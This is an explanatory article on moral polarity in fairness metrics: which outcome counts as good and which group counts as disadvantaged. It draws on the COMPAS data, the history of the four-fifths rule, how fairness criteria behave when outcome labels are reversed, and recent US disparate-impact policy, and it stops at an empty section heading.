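# Moral polarity in fairness criteria: when an outcome counts as good and a group counts as disadvantaged

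## What fairness criteria measure and what polarity means

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who waits in jail for a trial, treat different groups fairly. Much of the field relies on fairness criteria, which are statistical tests that divide people by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and compare how often each group receives some outcome or suffers some error. These tests can show a difference between groups, but to conclude that one group is worse off, an analyst also has to know which outcome is good for the person who receives it. Polarity here means labeling the two values of an outcome as good and bad, or two groups as privileged and disadvantaged. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, called the assumption of polarity "deontic polarization" ("deontic" means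 concerning what ought to be) and traced it to the conversion of a US hiring guideline into a general metric.

### Prediction, decision and effect

Suppose police arrest a man and a court has to decide what happens to him before his trial. Software uses his criminal history and some demographic information to predict how likely he is to be arrested again if the court releases him. A judge reads this prediction and makes the decision to release him, set bail or detain him. The effect on the man, who is the decision subject, is that he goes home or stays in jail, with whatever follows for his work and his family.

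Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, use this example throughout their catalogue of fairness definitions. They note that the literature usually reduces the judge's options to two, release or detain. A human judge may also weigh a defendant's well-being or duties as a caretaker, while a risk tool typically predicts only arrest and failure to appear in court. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction affects people only through a rule for using it, so a decision that is fair at one cut-off score may be unfair at another. A high risk score is therefore neither good nor bad for the defendant until somebody acts on it.

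### The two-by-two table and its rates

Most criteria use three facts about each person: the person's group (*A*), what actually happened (*Y*), and the decision (*D*). *Y* and *D* are each coded 1 or 0. For instance, *Y* = 1 if police arrested the defendant again. Researchers often have only a score, so they treat a score above the cut-off as *D* = 1. Crossing *D* with *Y* gives four cells.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
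|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | true positive | false positive |
| D = 0 | false negative | true negative |

Four rates come out of this table, each computed separately for every group *a*:

- Selection rate, P(D = 1 | A = a): the share of the group that receives D = 1.
- True positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a): the share that receives D = 1 among members with Y = 1.
- False positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a): the share that receives D = 1 among members with Y = 0.
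- Positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a): the share with Y = 1 among members who receive D = 1.

A criterion then requires one or more of these rates to be the same for groups *a* and *b*:

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Equalized odds: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.
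- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

All four criteria are equations that treat the two groups symmetrically. If demographic parity holds, it holds whether *D* = 1 means being hired or being jailed. Polarity matters when the equality fails and someone wants to know which group is disadvantaged.

Equal opportunity needs a polarity sooner, because it covers only people with *Y* = 1, and that choice needs a justification. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion, together with equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They justified the choice by saying that people often think of *Y* = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as admission to a college, a promotion or not defaulting on a loan. They reasoned that people who will repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting it in the first place.

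### Two senses of "positive"

In statistics, a positive is a case that has the property under study, even when that property is bad for the person, such as a disease. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses this sense. Its positive instances are the people who truly have the property, whether that is a medical condition, an interest in a product or a future arrest. Hardt and his co-authors instead use positive to mean good for the person, but their coding is inconsistent. Their paper gives "default on loan" as an example of the target *Y* shortly before giving "not defaulting on a loan" as an example of the advantaged *Y* = 1.

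The two senses need not agree. Mitchell and colleagues choose their coding so that a decision counts as correct when *D* equals *Y*. In lending, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay and *D* = 1 means the bank grants the loan. In bail, *Y* = 1 means a new arrest and *D* = 1 means detention. This convention is sensible, but it assigns 1 to a benefit in lending and to a burden in bail. *Parity Measures*, a set of lecture notes that spells out every rate for both settings, notes that the positive category is a good outcome in lending, unlike in bail.

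The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" also depend on which outcome is called positive. A false positive in bail is a defendant who was jailed but would have stayed out of trouble. In lending, it is a borrower who received a loan and defaulted. A false negative in bail is a mistake from the court's point of view, but it lets the defendant go home. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. That is probably too sweeping for the criteria above. Mitchell et al. interpret predictive parity as reflecting the decision-maker's view, and equal error rates as coming closer to the view of the people judged.

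Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of an open-source fairness toolkit, uses both senses in its discussion of equalized odds. It describes a recidivism model as predicting a negative outcome, and later treats *Y* = 1 as marking the people who received resources.

The best-known data in the field show how far apart the two senses can pull. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. Their published counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and give these rates:

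| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share scored 5 or above) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

White defendants are selected, meaning given a high score, at about 59% of the Black rate. Someone used to hiring data, where selection means a job, would take white defendants for the disadvantaged group, and their lower true positive rate would seem to confirm it. Someone who knows that a high score can keep a person in jail would conclude from the same table that Black defendants are disadvantaged. When a high score is coded as the positive outcome, equal opportunity requires that Black and white reoffenders have the same chance of a high score, even though defendants want to avoid one.

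The public argument over COMPAS was about something else. ProPublica objected to the unequal false positive rates, and the tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR,

where the abbreviations stand for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value and the true positive rate. In these data *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With *p* unequal and the predictive values equal, the two error rates cannot both match across groups. So the quarrel concerned which rate to equalize. Whether a high score was bad for the defendant was not in dispute.

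Even that reading depends on a fact from outside the table, because the table records scores but not judges' decisions. ProPublica kept only scores from the pretrial stage, because Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, and discarded those from probation, parole and other stages. This cut the sample from 18,610 people to 11,757 before any error rates were calculated. Readers need to know how the county used the score to justify treating the flag as a burden.

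### Outcome polarity and group polarity

Outcome polarity means labeling one value of an outcome good and the other bad. For example, employed is good and rejected is bad. Group polarity means labeling one group privileged and another disadvantaged before anyone has compared their rates. Watkins and her co-authors call any two-valued variable labeled in this way a deontically polarized binary variable. In the revised version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) again treat the outcome and the group as two separate cases of such a variable.

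Whether an outcome is good and whether a group is disadvantaged are separate questions because an analyst can get one right and the other wrong. Mitchell et al. note that much of the literature uses two groups, advantaged and disadvantaged, and that how attributes such as race or gender map onto them depends heavily on context. A group can be disadvantaged in society at large and still receive a particular benefit more often than others.

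The effect of choosing the wrong favourable outcome also depends on which group is treated as disadvantaged. A common one-sided test, given in the lecture notes, flags a disparity when group *a*'s selection rate divided by group *b*'s is below 0.8. Suppose an analyst correctly takes Black defendants as the disadvantaged group *a*, but leaves "scored 5 or above" as the favourable outcome. On the COMPAS counts the ratio is 58.8 / 34.8, or about 1.7, so the test misses the disparity. If the groups were swapped, the ratio would fall below 0.8 and the test would wrongly identify white defendants as disadvantaged.

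The COMPAS example suggests that a person can compute a criterion correctly and still identify the wrong group as disadvantaged, because the polarity behind it is wrong. It is an easy case, since anyone who reads the column heading can correct the mistake. Polarity can go wrong in three ways, which need different remedies.

The coding may be backwards for everyone, as when an analyst treats the value 1 as favourable but 1 means detention, which nobody in the data wants. The documentation usually has the information needed to correct this. The analyst can then swap the label, although that can change the size of a ratio as well as its direction.

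The same label may be good in one use and bad in another. Chouldechova limits her analysis of harm to uses in which a high-risk defendant receives a stricter penalty, because risk scores have other uses. A US federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, is meant to inform efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring what she calls a benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* offers a thought experiment: COMPAS's extra false positives among Black inmates would seem unfair to them if the scores led to imprisonment, but not if they led to helpful services. The data could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the label column cannot settle its polarity, and a polarity that is right for one agency may be wrong for the next one to adopt the tool.

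The hardest case is an outcome that, within a single application, is good for some people and bad for others. Mitchell et al. state that demographic parity measures how benefits and harms are distributed only if one decision is always preferable to the people affected, whatever their *Y*. They find this assumption plausible for release from jail and college admission, but note in a footnote on lending that a loan can damage the credit of someone who is unable to repay it. Watkins and Chen raise a similar doubt about bail granted to people who cannot afford it.

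Differences in how much people benefit from an outcome are a lesser problem. Being refused a loan for education probably hurts more than being refused one for a holiday home, but both refusals hurt. Polarity fails only when the same outcome is good for one person and bad for another.

A little algebra shows where the criteria hide this. Let *b*₁ be the effect of *D* = 1 on a person with *Y* = 1, let *b*₀ be its effect on a person with *Y* = 0, and count *D* = 0 as no effect. If *b*₁ and *b*₀ are equal, a group's average effect is that common value times its selection rate, so comparing selection rates compares welfare. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) attributes this assumption of equal effects to the familiar table-based metrics in general. It fits demographic parity well. Predictive parity is different, as a result in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) implies. Among the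 members of a group who receive *D* = 1, the average effect is

b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) × PPV.

If *b*₁ and *b*₀ are each the same in every group but differ from each other, equal predictive values mean equal average effects among recipients. If *b*₁ equals *b*₀, the average effect doesn't depend on the predictive value, so the criterion has no bearing on benefit.

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups, G and H, of 100 people each. It lends to 60 people in G, of whom 30 repay and 30 default, and to 40 people in H, of whom 38 repay and 2 default. H's selection rate is two-thirds of G's, so by demographic parity H is the disadvantaged group. But if a repaid loan counts as a gain of 1 for the borrower and a default as a loss of 1, G's total is zero and H's is plus 36, so G is the disadvantaged group. Treating refusal as the favourable outcome for everyone would also be wrong, because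 the loans helped 68 of the 100 borrowers and hurt the other 32.

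## How the four-fifths rule became a general fairness metric

Assuming that a positive decision is good for the applicant seems safer in hiring than in lending, because people who apply for a job generally want it. US regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for hiring and similar employment decisions. Computer scientists later turned it into a test for any yes-or-no decision, and Watkins and colleagues argue that this process added moral labels for outcomes and groups. Their argument is strong for groups but weaker for outcomes, because the original rule already relied on the assumption that being selected is good.

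### The rule and its origins

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the ban to disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but its lowest jobs. As the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains recounts, these requirements disproportionately kept out Black applicants and were unrelated to how well people did the work. An employer may keep a practice with a disparate impact if it can show a business need.

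In 1978 four federal agencies jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how they would judge hiring tests and similar procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, an investigator computes the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group and divides each rate by the highest one. The agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which for most purposes means the same as disparate impact.

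The agencies later published questions and answers with a worked example. In it, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The investigator divides each group's rate by the highest rate, whichever group has it. Here the highest is the 60% rate for white applicants, which gives the other groups ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule flags only the result for American Indians.

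The paragraph also allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. In their questions and answers, the agencies said the four-fifths rule was a rule of thumb, not a legal definition.

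In the 2024 version of their paper, Watkins and colleagues trace the rule to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% figure, only an anecdote about the drafters' meeting that a handbook for employers printed decades later. According to the anecdote, some drafters wanted a statistical significance test, but the commission's staff could not realistically run one in every case. The drafters also disagreed about the threshold, some favoring 70% and others 90%, and they settled on the midpoint.

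Federal officials adopted the rule for the same practical reason. A 1974 memo from the office that oversaw federal contractors used it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. By 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, faced an estimated caseload of up to 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair wanted to concentrate on the cases with the most money at stake. The ratio, which anyone could calculate by hand, helped sort the cases.

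Courts have given the rule less weight. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it has never been a legal rule. A plaintiff who shows a ratio below 0.8 may still fail at the opening stage of a lawsuit, and an employer can still be found liable when the ratio is above 0.8. One reason is that the ratio is unreliable in small samples. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, which suggests adverse impact against women. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67 but would suggest adverse impact against men.

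The rule's result also depends on how selective an employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths test with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points. Courts therefore tend to rely on significance tests, but with enough data these detect differences too small to matter.

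### A definition for any data set

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, wanted to check for bias without seeing the algorithm that makes the decisions. Their idea was to examine the data instead, and for that they needed a mathematical definition. They took a data set with a protected attribute *X* and a yes-or-no class *C*, such as "will hire", and defined it as having disparate impact if

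P(C = YES | X = 0) / P(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8.

YES is the "positive outcome class", *X* = 1 is the majority and *X* = 0 is the minority. The ratio is therefore always the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's, even when the minority's rate is higher. The definition also differs slightly from the federal rule at the threshold. The Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example, whose ratio is exactly 0.80, fall outside the federal rule but within this definition. Feldman and his co-authors later restate the test with a strict inequality, which would exclude these applicants again.

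The definition is useful because it connects unequal selection to how accurately someone can guess a person's group from the selection decision. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. Someone who sees only the hiring decisions might guess that everyone hired is white and everyone rejected is Black. That guess is wrong for 40% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants. The balanced error rate is the average of the two, 35%.

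Now let β be the minority's selection rate. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, the majority's rate is β / 0.8, or 1.25β, and the balanced error rate of the same guess is

[(1 − 1.25β) + β] / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

With β at 30%, this comes to 46.25%. The guess above has a lower error rate, which is consistent with the hiring ratio of 0.5. Feldman and colleagues prove that the implication holds in both directions. An auditor can therefore try to predict people's group from the other columns of a data set. If the best predictor has an error rate above the threshold, no classifier that uses those columns can produce disparate impact by Feldman and colleagues' definition.

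This method does not require a privileged group, and only the ratio treats the two groups differently. The balanced error rate stays the same if the groups swap names, and so does the procedure for repairing data, which moves both groups' scores to a common distribution.

The paper's example of a repair shows the problem. It uses invented test scores with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100 for women, and a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50 for men. If both distributions are normal, a college with a cut-off of 500 would admit about 69% of women and 2% of men. According to the paper, *X* = 0 would stand for women and *X* = 1 for men in most cases of gender discrimination. With that coding, the ratio of women's admission rate to men's is about 30. The result does not count as disparate impact under the paper's definition, even though the college rejects nearly every man and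 the repair would close the gap.

### From guideline to metric in five steps

Watkins and her co-authors reconstruct how the federal paragraph became this definition through a series of small edits. The first four are meant to broaden the statement, the setting it applies to, or both, and the fifth applies the result to a particular data set. They mark an edit as faulty when the broader version does not follow from the narrower one.

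| Edit | Result | Polarity it brings in | Marked as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the enforcement agency | A ratio below 0.8 is no longer evidence for an agency but the definition of disparate impact | None | Yes |
| Replace "selection" with "positive outcome" | The test covers any decision with a good and a bad value, inside or outside employment | Outcome | No |
| Replace "race, sex, or ethnic group" with any binary attribute | The test compares two groups, one of which carries a positive label | Group, as a label only | Yes |
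| Replace the highest-rate group with the majority | The reference group is the same whatever the rates turn out to be | Group, in the formula | Yes |
| Apply the statement to a data set | The rows of the data become the population under comparison | Both columns now need labels | No |

The second edit gives the outcome a polarity. The third gives one group a positive label, but the label has no effect because the test still divides by the highest rate. The fourth edit makes the labeled group's rate the denominator. From then on, an analyst has to settle the polarities of the outcome and the group separately.

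Watkins and colleagues formally define a deontically polarized binary variable only as a random variable that takes either a positive or a negative value. The definition leaves open what makes a value positive and for whom. In their discussion, they associate the two values of an outcome with good and bad, and the two groups with inclusion and exclusion.

They then ask how much of this polarity a better formula could remove. It could remove the group's polarity entirely, for example by returning to the highest rate as the denominator. They argue that no formula can completely remove the outcome's polarity, for two reasons. First, somebody has to choose which outcome to count, because the ratio of hiring rates generally differs from the ratio of rejection rates. Second, even a sensible choice depends on the assumption that the outcome is good for everyone who gets it, although a job may be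 exploitative or far below a worker's skills.

The first reason is weaker than they suggest. An analyst has to choose which value to count but doesn't have to call it good. The COMPAS table, for example, counted high risk scores, which no defendant wants. A test that flags a large gap in either direction could also count an unwanted outcome, without specifying which group is worse off. The analyst has to make a moral judgment when naming the disadvantaged group, and the second reason fully applies there.

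### Errors and modeling choices

Dropping the agency, one of the faults in the table, is a mistake when somebody presents the resulting number as a legal finding, but it is harmless in a definition used within a technical paper. Feldman and colleagues were also more careful than the table suggests. They point out that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula, that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, and that their definition ignores statistical significance. The name causes more trouble than the mathematics, because a user who computes a metric called "disparate impact" may easily believe that they have checked legal compliance. Watkins and her co-authors ask the field to stop using the name for this reason.

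The change from "selection" to "positive outcome" is harder to judge. In their abstract, Watkins and colleagues say the moral element was absent from the original rule. But when they analyze this change, they do not call it faulty. They write that the rule already presumed that employment is good, and that any wider version must keep that presumption.

The paper's analysis is more accurate than its abstract. The Guidelines define discrimination as an adverse impact on hiring, promotion and other opportunities, which only makes sense if those are worth having. But the Guidelines also apply to demotions. An investigator who followed the four-fifths rule literally would treat the group with the highest demotion rate as the best-off group and compare every other group with it. A sensible investigator would instead compare the share of each group that kept their rank. So the rule always depended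 on its users to know which outcome was good, and in employment they usually did. The general version still depends on that knowledge, but it is no longer tied to a setting where users can be expected to have it.

Feldman and his co-authors run their experiments on three data sets, only one of which involves the kind of decision the Guidelines address. That one covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. The second has 1,000 German credit records labeled "good" or "bad", and the protected attribute is age, which the Guidelines leave out. The third has 48,842 people, classified by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. A higher income is plausibly good for nearly everyone, but nobody selects people to receive it, so the four-fifths rule has little to do with the comparison.

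The method does not require reducing the groups to two. For an attribute with several values, Feldman and his co-authors propose picking one group as the default and comparing each of the others with it. They acknowledge that this ignores how one group's gain may be another's loss, but defend it as matching how lawyers think about discrimination. The federal rule also compares groups in pairs. Merging groups loses more information, as when they combined Black and Hispanic firefighters into a single "non-white" category. In the agencies' example, merging could hide the one result that the rule flags. If equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and American Indian people applied, their combined hiring rate would be 48% and the ratio exactly 0.80.

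Making the majority the reference group is the wrong way to generalize the rule, because the majority does not have the highest rate in every population. Watkins and colleagues observe that this choice misdescribes a minority that does better than the majority. A one-sided test could still be reasonable for another purpose, such as checking whether a remedy for one particular group had worked, but the four-fifths rule would not justify it.

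Feldman and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They explain that they code the minority as 0 and the majority as 1 for "notational convenience only", and that the coding reflects no judgment about the groups. Watkins and Chen concede this restriction in their limitations section, but they take the phrase to be about the choice of four-fifths, when in the original it is about the group labels. The disclaimer is therefore more relevant to the dispute over polarity than they allow, but it still does not answer their objection. If the labels were only notation, swapping them would not change the result, but here it inverts the ratio.

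This confusion extends beyond computer scientists. Watkins and Chen describe the rule in their introduction as a comparison with the "dominant group", although they quote the correct text in an appendix. Raghavan and Kim, one of whom is a law professor, describe it as comparing a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one. They may mean only the groups with the lower and higher rates. But a reader could easily take the words to refer to standing in society, and so arrive at the majority-based version even without a formula.

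The five steps are a reconstruction of the history. Watkins and Chen do not show that anyone reasoned through them in this order, and they acknowledge that it is hard to assess how the 2014 definition is linked to the metric's later spread in software. Feldman and his co-authors also cite earlier work on the 80% rule by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, so their paper was not the only way the rule entered computer science. The comparison is much better evidence of how the metric differs from the guideline than of how that difference arose.

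The change in how the ratio is used may matter as much as the changes in wording. Raghavan and Kim distinguish between using a ratio to examine an employer's past decisions and using it as a target while building a model. In the second case, a developer sets the software to find the most accurate model whose ratio stays above 0.8. Some developers do this by hand, testing a hiring model, removing the data that contribute to a gap, and rebuilding it until it passes. A developer may also choose a cut-off score at which the groups pass at similar rates, even though the model's ranking strongly favors one of them. If an employer then interviews people in order of rank, the gap between the groups returns.

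Treating the wrong outcome as the good one does more damage when the ratio is a target that a model must meet. An investigator who sees an odd result can ask what the employer was selecting people for, but an automated search has no such check. If a developer codes a burden as the positive outcome, the one-sided test will accept a model that imposes the burden on the minority twice as often as on the majority.

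### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The US government is now trying to abandon the legal doctrine from which the metric takes its name. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Bains, who worked in the Biden White House and opposes the order, notes that the Justice Department then repealed its disparate-impact regulations without taking public comment. The repeal, published on December 10, 2025, concerned Title VI, which bars discrimination in programs that receive federal money. It did not change the Uniform Guidelines, which concern employment.

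The EEOC also stopped investigating disparate-impact cases, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, while noting that they were still in effect. Its main objection is that the Guidelines allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race.

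The Office of Legal Counsel would keep a much narrower form of liability. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

One of the opinion's central examples is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the lawsuit that produced the firefighter data in Feldman and his co-authors' experiments. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had itself discriminated, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. Both sides agreed that a promotion was good for the person who got it, so labeling the outcome correctly could not settle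 their disagreement about whether unequal promotion rates justified throwing out the exam.

Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective July 31, 2026, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical impact on private employers as limited. The EEOC's own rescission has gone more slowly. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the agency stated that its action would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

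Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations, but it would not repeal disparate impact law. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can take it out of the statute. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick points out that private plaintiffs can still sue. Their lawsuits do not depend on the four-fifths rule, because plaintiffs can use a test of statistical significance instead. Some state laws may also still require employers to collect data on race and sex, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes.

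## What changes when the outcome label is reversed

A firm that promotes 30% of a group passes over the other 70%, and an analyst can compare groups on either rate. Some fairness measures give the same answer both ways, apart from a change of sign. But the size of the ratio behind the four-fifths rule depends on which outcome the analyst counts, even when everyone agrees which outcome is good.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees in each of two groups. In a round of layoffs, it keeps 90 from group 0 and 96 from group 1. Group 0's retention rate divided by group 1's is 90/96, or 0.94, which is well above 0.8. But the firm lays off 10% of group 0 and only 4% of group 1, so the layoff ratio is 2.5.

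Suppose the data code "laid off" as 1 and an analyst treats 1 as the favourable outcome. Feldman and colleagues' one-sided test divides the minority's rate by the majority's and flags only low values, so if group 0 is the minority, its ratio of 2.5 passes. The federal version gives a worse result because it divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Group 0 now has the highest "selection" rate and group 1's ratio is 0.4, so the analyst concludes that group 1 is disadvantaged, although it was laid off at a lower rate.

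An analyst who knows that layoffs are bad still has to choose between comparing retention rates and comparing layoff rates, and one ratio can show little disparity while the other shows a large one. The retention ratio is a weak test when layoffs are rare. If the firm lays off no more than 20% of any group, the ratio cannot fall below 0.8, even if everyone who loses a job belongs to the same group. The layoff ratio can make a small gap look large. If a large firm lays off two people per thousand in one group and one per thousand in the other, the ratio is 2, but the gap is only a tenth of a percentage point.

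### Swapping outcomes and swapping groups

Let *P*ₓ be the number of people in group *x* who have the outcome being counted, and *N*ₓ the number who do not. If the outcome is keeping one's job, *P*₀ = 90, *N*₀ = 10, *P*₁ = 96 and *N*₁ = 4. The retention ratio is

[P₀ / (P₀ + N₀)] / [P₁ / (P₁ + N₁)] = (1 + N₁/P₁) / (1 + N₀/P₀) = 0.94.

Watkins and colleagues derive this formula correctly in both versions of their paper. They then say that if the other outcome were the positive one, the metric would take the reciprocal value, (1 + N₀/P₀) / (1 + N₁/P₁). This is a slip. The reciprocal is what an analyst gets by swapping the groups, and here it is 96/90, or 1.07. Swapping the outcomes means exchanging *P* and *N* within each group, which gives

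[N₀ / (P₀ + N₀)] / [N₁ / (P₁ + N₁)] = (1 + P₁/N₁) / (1 + P₀/N₀) = (1 + 24) / (1 + 9) = 2.5.

The two operations rarely agree. If the retention rates are *s*₀ and *s*₁, they give the same number only when

(1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁) = s₁ / s₀, which means s₀(1 − s₀) = s₁(1 − s₁).

That happens when the two rates are equal or add up to 100%, as with 40% and 60%.

Despite the slip, the paper's conclusion that the metric depends on which outcome is called positive still holds. Earlier in the same section, Watkins and her co-authors correctly say that counting the other outcome creates a different metric. But the slip makes the problem look easier than it is. If reversing the outcome only inverted the ratio, an analyst could handle the reversal by checking both the ratio and its reciprocal. Watkins and colleagues propose a symmetrized test like this to remove the group's polarity, which flags a result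 if the smaller of the ratio and its reciprocal is 0.8 or less. The smaller number is 0.94 for retention and 0.4 for layoffs, so the same layoffs pass the test when it is calculated on retention and fail when it is calculated on layoffs.

Their restatement of the symmetrized test also gets the upper limit for the ratio wrong. It gives the limit as 1/(1 − τ), which is 5 when the threshold τ is 0.8. The correct limit is 1/τ, or 1.25. With the printed limit, a layoff ratio of 2.5 would pass.

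### What happens to each criterion

The four-fifths ratio uses only the decision. Other criteria also use what happened, so reversing the outcome means relabelling both the decision and what happened. Suppose the firm chose whom to lay off by predicting who would meet next year's targets. Let *Y* = 1 if a person would meet them and *D* = 1 if the firm keeps that person. In each group, 80 people would meet the targets and 20 would miss them. The firm keeps 78 of the 80 in both groups. Of the 20 who would miss, it keeps 12 in group 0 and 18 in group 1, so it keeps 90 and 96 people in total, as before.

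After the reversal, *Y* = 1 means missing the targets and *D* = 1 means being laid off. True positives and true negatives swap, as do false positives and false negatives. The new true positive rate is therefore the old true negative rate, which was the share with *D* = 0 among people with *Y* = 0. The new positive predictive value is the old negative predictive value, which was the share with *Y* = 0 among people with *D* = 0.

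| Criterion | Requirement after reversing both labels, in the original terms | Group 0 and group 1 before | Group 0 and group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Unchanged | 90% and 96% | 10% and 4% |
| Equalized odds | Unchanged | True positive rates 97.5% and 97.5%; false positive rates 60% and 90% | True positive rates 40% and 10%; false positive rates 2.5% and 2.5% |
| Equal accuracy | Unchanged | 86% and 80% | 86% and 80% |
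| Calibration | Unchanged | Needs scores | Needs scores |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true negative rates | 97.5% and 97.5% | 40% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Equal negative predictive values | 86.7% and 81.3% | 80% and 50% |

Demographic parity still holds after the reversal because two groups with equal retention rates also have equal layoff rates. Equalized odds still holds because it requires both error rates to match across groups, and the reversal only swaps the two rates. Accuracy is the share of people for whom *D* equals *Y*, which is the same whatever the two values are called. Calibration means that in every group, the share of people with *Y* = 1 at a given score equals that score. It also still holds, because if 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 meet their targets, then 20% miss them, which matches their reversed score of 0.2.

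The same layoffs can satisfy equal opportunity under one coding and violate it under the other. In the original coding, the firm satisfies the criterion exactly, because capable employees have the same chance of keeping their jobs in both groups. When the coding is reversed, the firm violates it badly, because it lays off 40% of the weaker performers in group 0 and only 10% of those in group 1. An employee in group 0 might reasonably care about that difference, but equal opportunity covers only whichever people are coded as *Y* = 1.

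The two criteria that change under label reversal are sensitive to different labels. Equal opportunity looks at people with *Y* = 1, so it changes when an analyst reverses *Y*, whether or not they also reverse *D*. Predictive parity looks at people with *D* = 1, so it changes when an analyst reverses *D*. Someone who inherits a data set therefore needs to check both columns, because one can be coded correctly while the other is reversed.

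The COMPAS scores show the effect in real data. If an analyst codes a low score and no new arrest as 1, equal opportunity compares how often people who had no new arrest received low scores, instead of comparing reoffenders. The rates are 55% for Black defendants and 77% for white defendants, the same gap as in the false positive rates that ProPublica objected to. Predictive parity now compares how often defendants with low scores had no new arrest, which was 65% for Black defendants and 71% for white defendants.

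In the table, survival refers to exact equality, which real data seldom show, so an analyst usually has to measure the gap between rates. The difference in selection rates is −6 percentage points for retention and +6 for layoffs, so a rule that allows gaps of up to 5 points gives the same result in both codings, but a rule that allows ratios down to 0.8 does not. Not every signed difference changes sign. Group 0's accuracy is 6 points higher in both codings, and the difference in true positive rates goes from 0 to +30 points.

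### Counting the living or the dead

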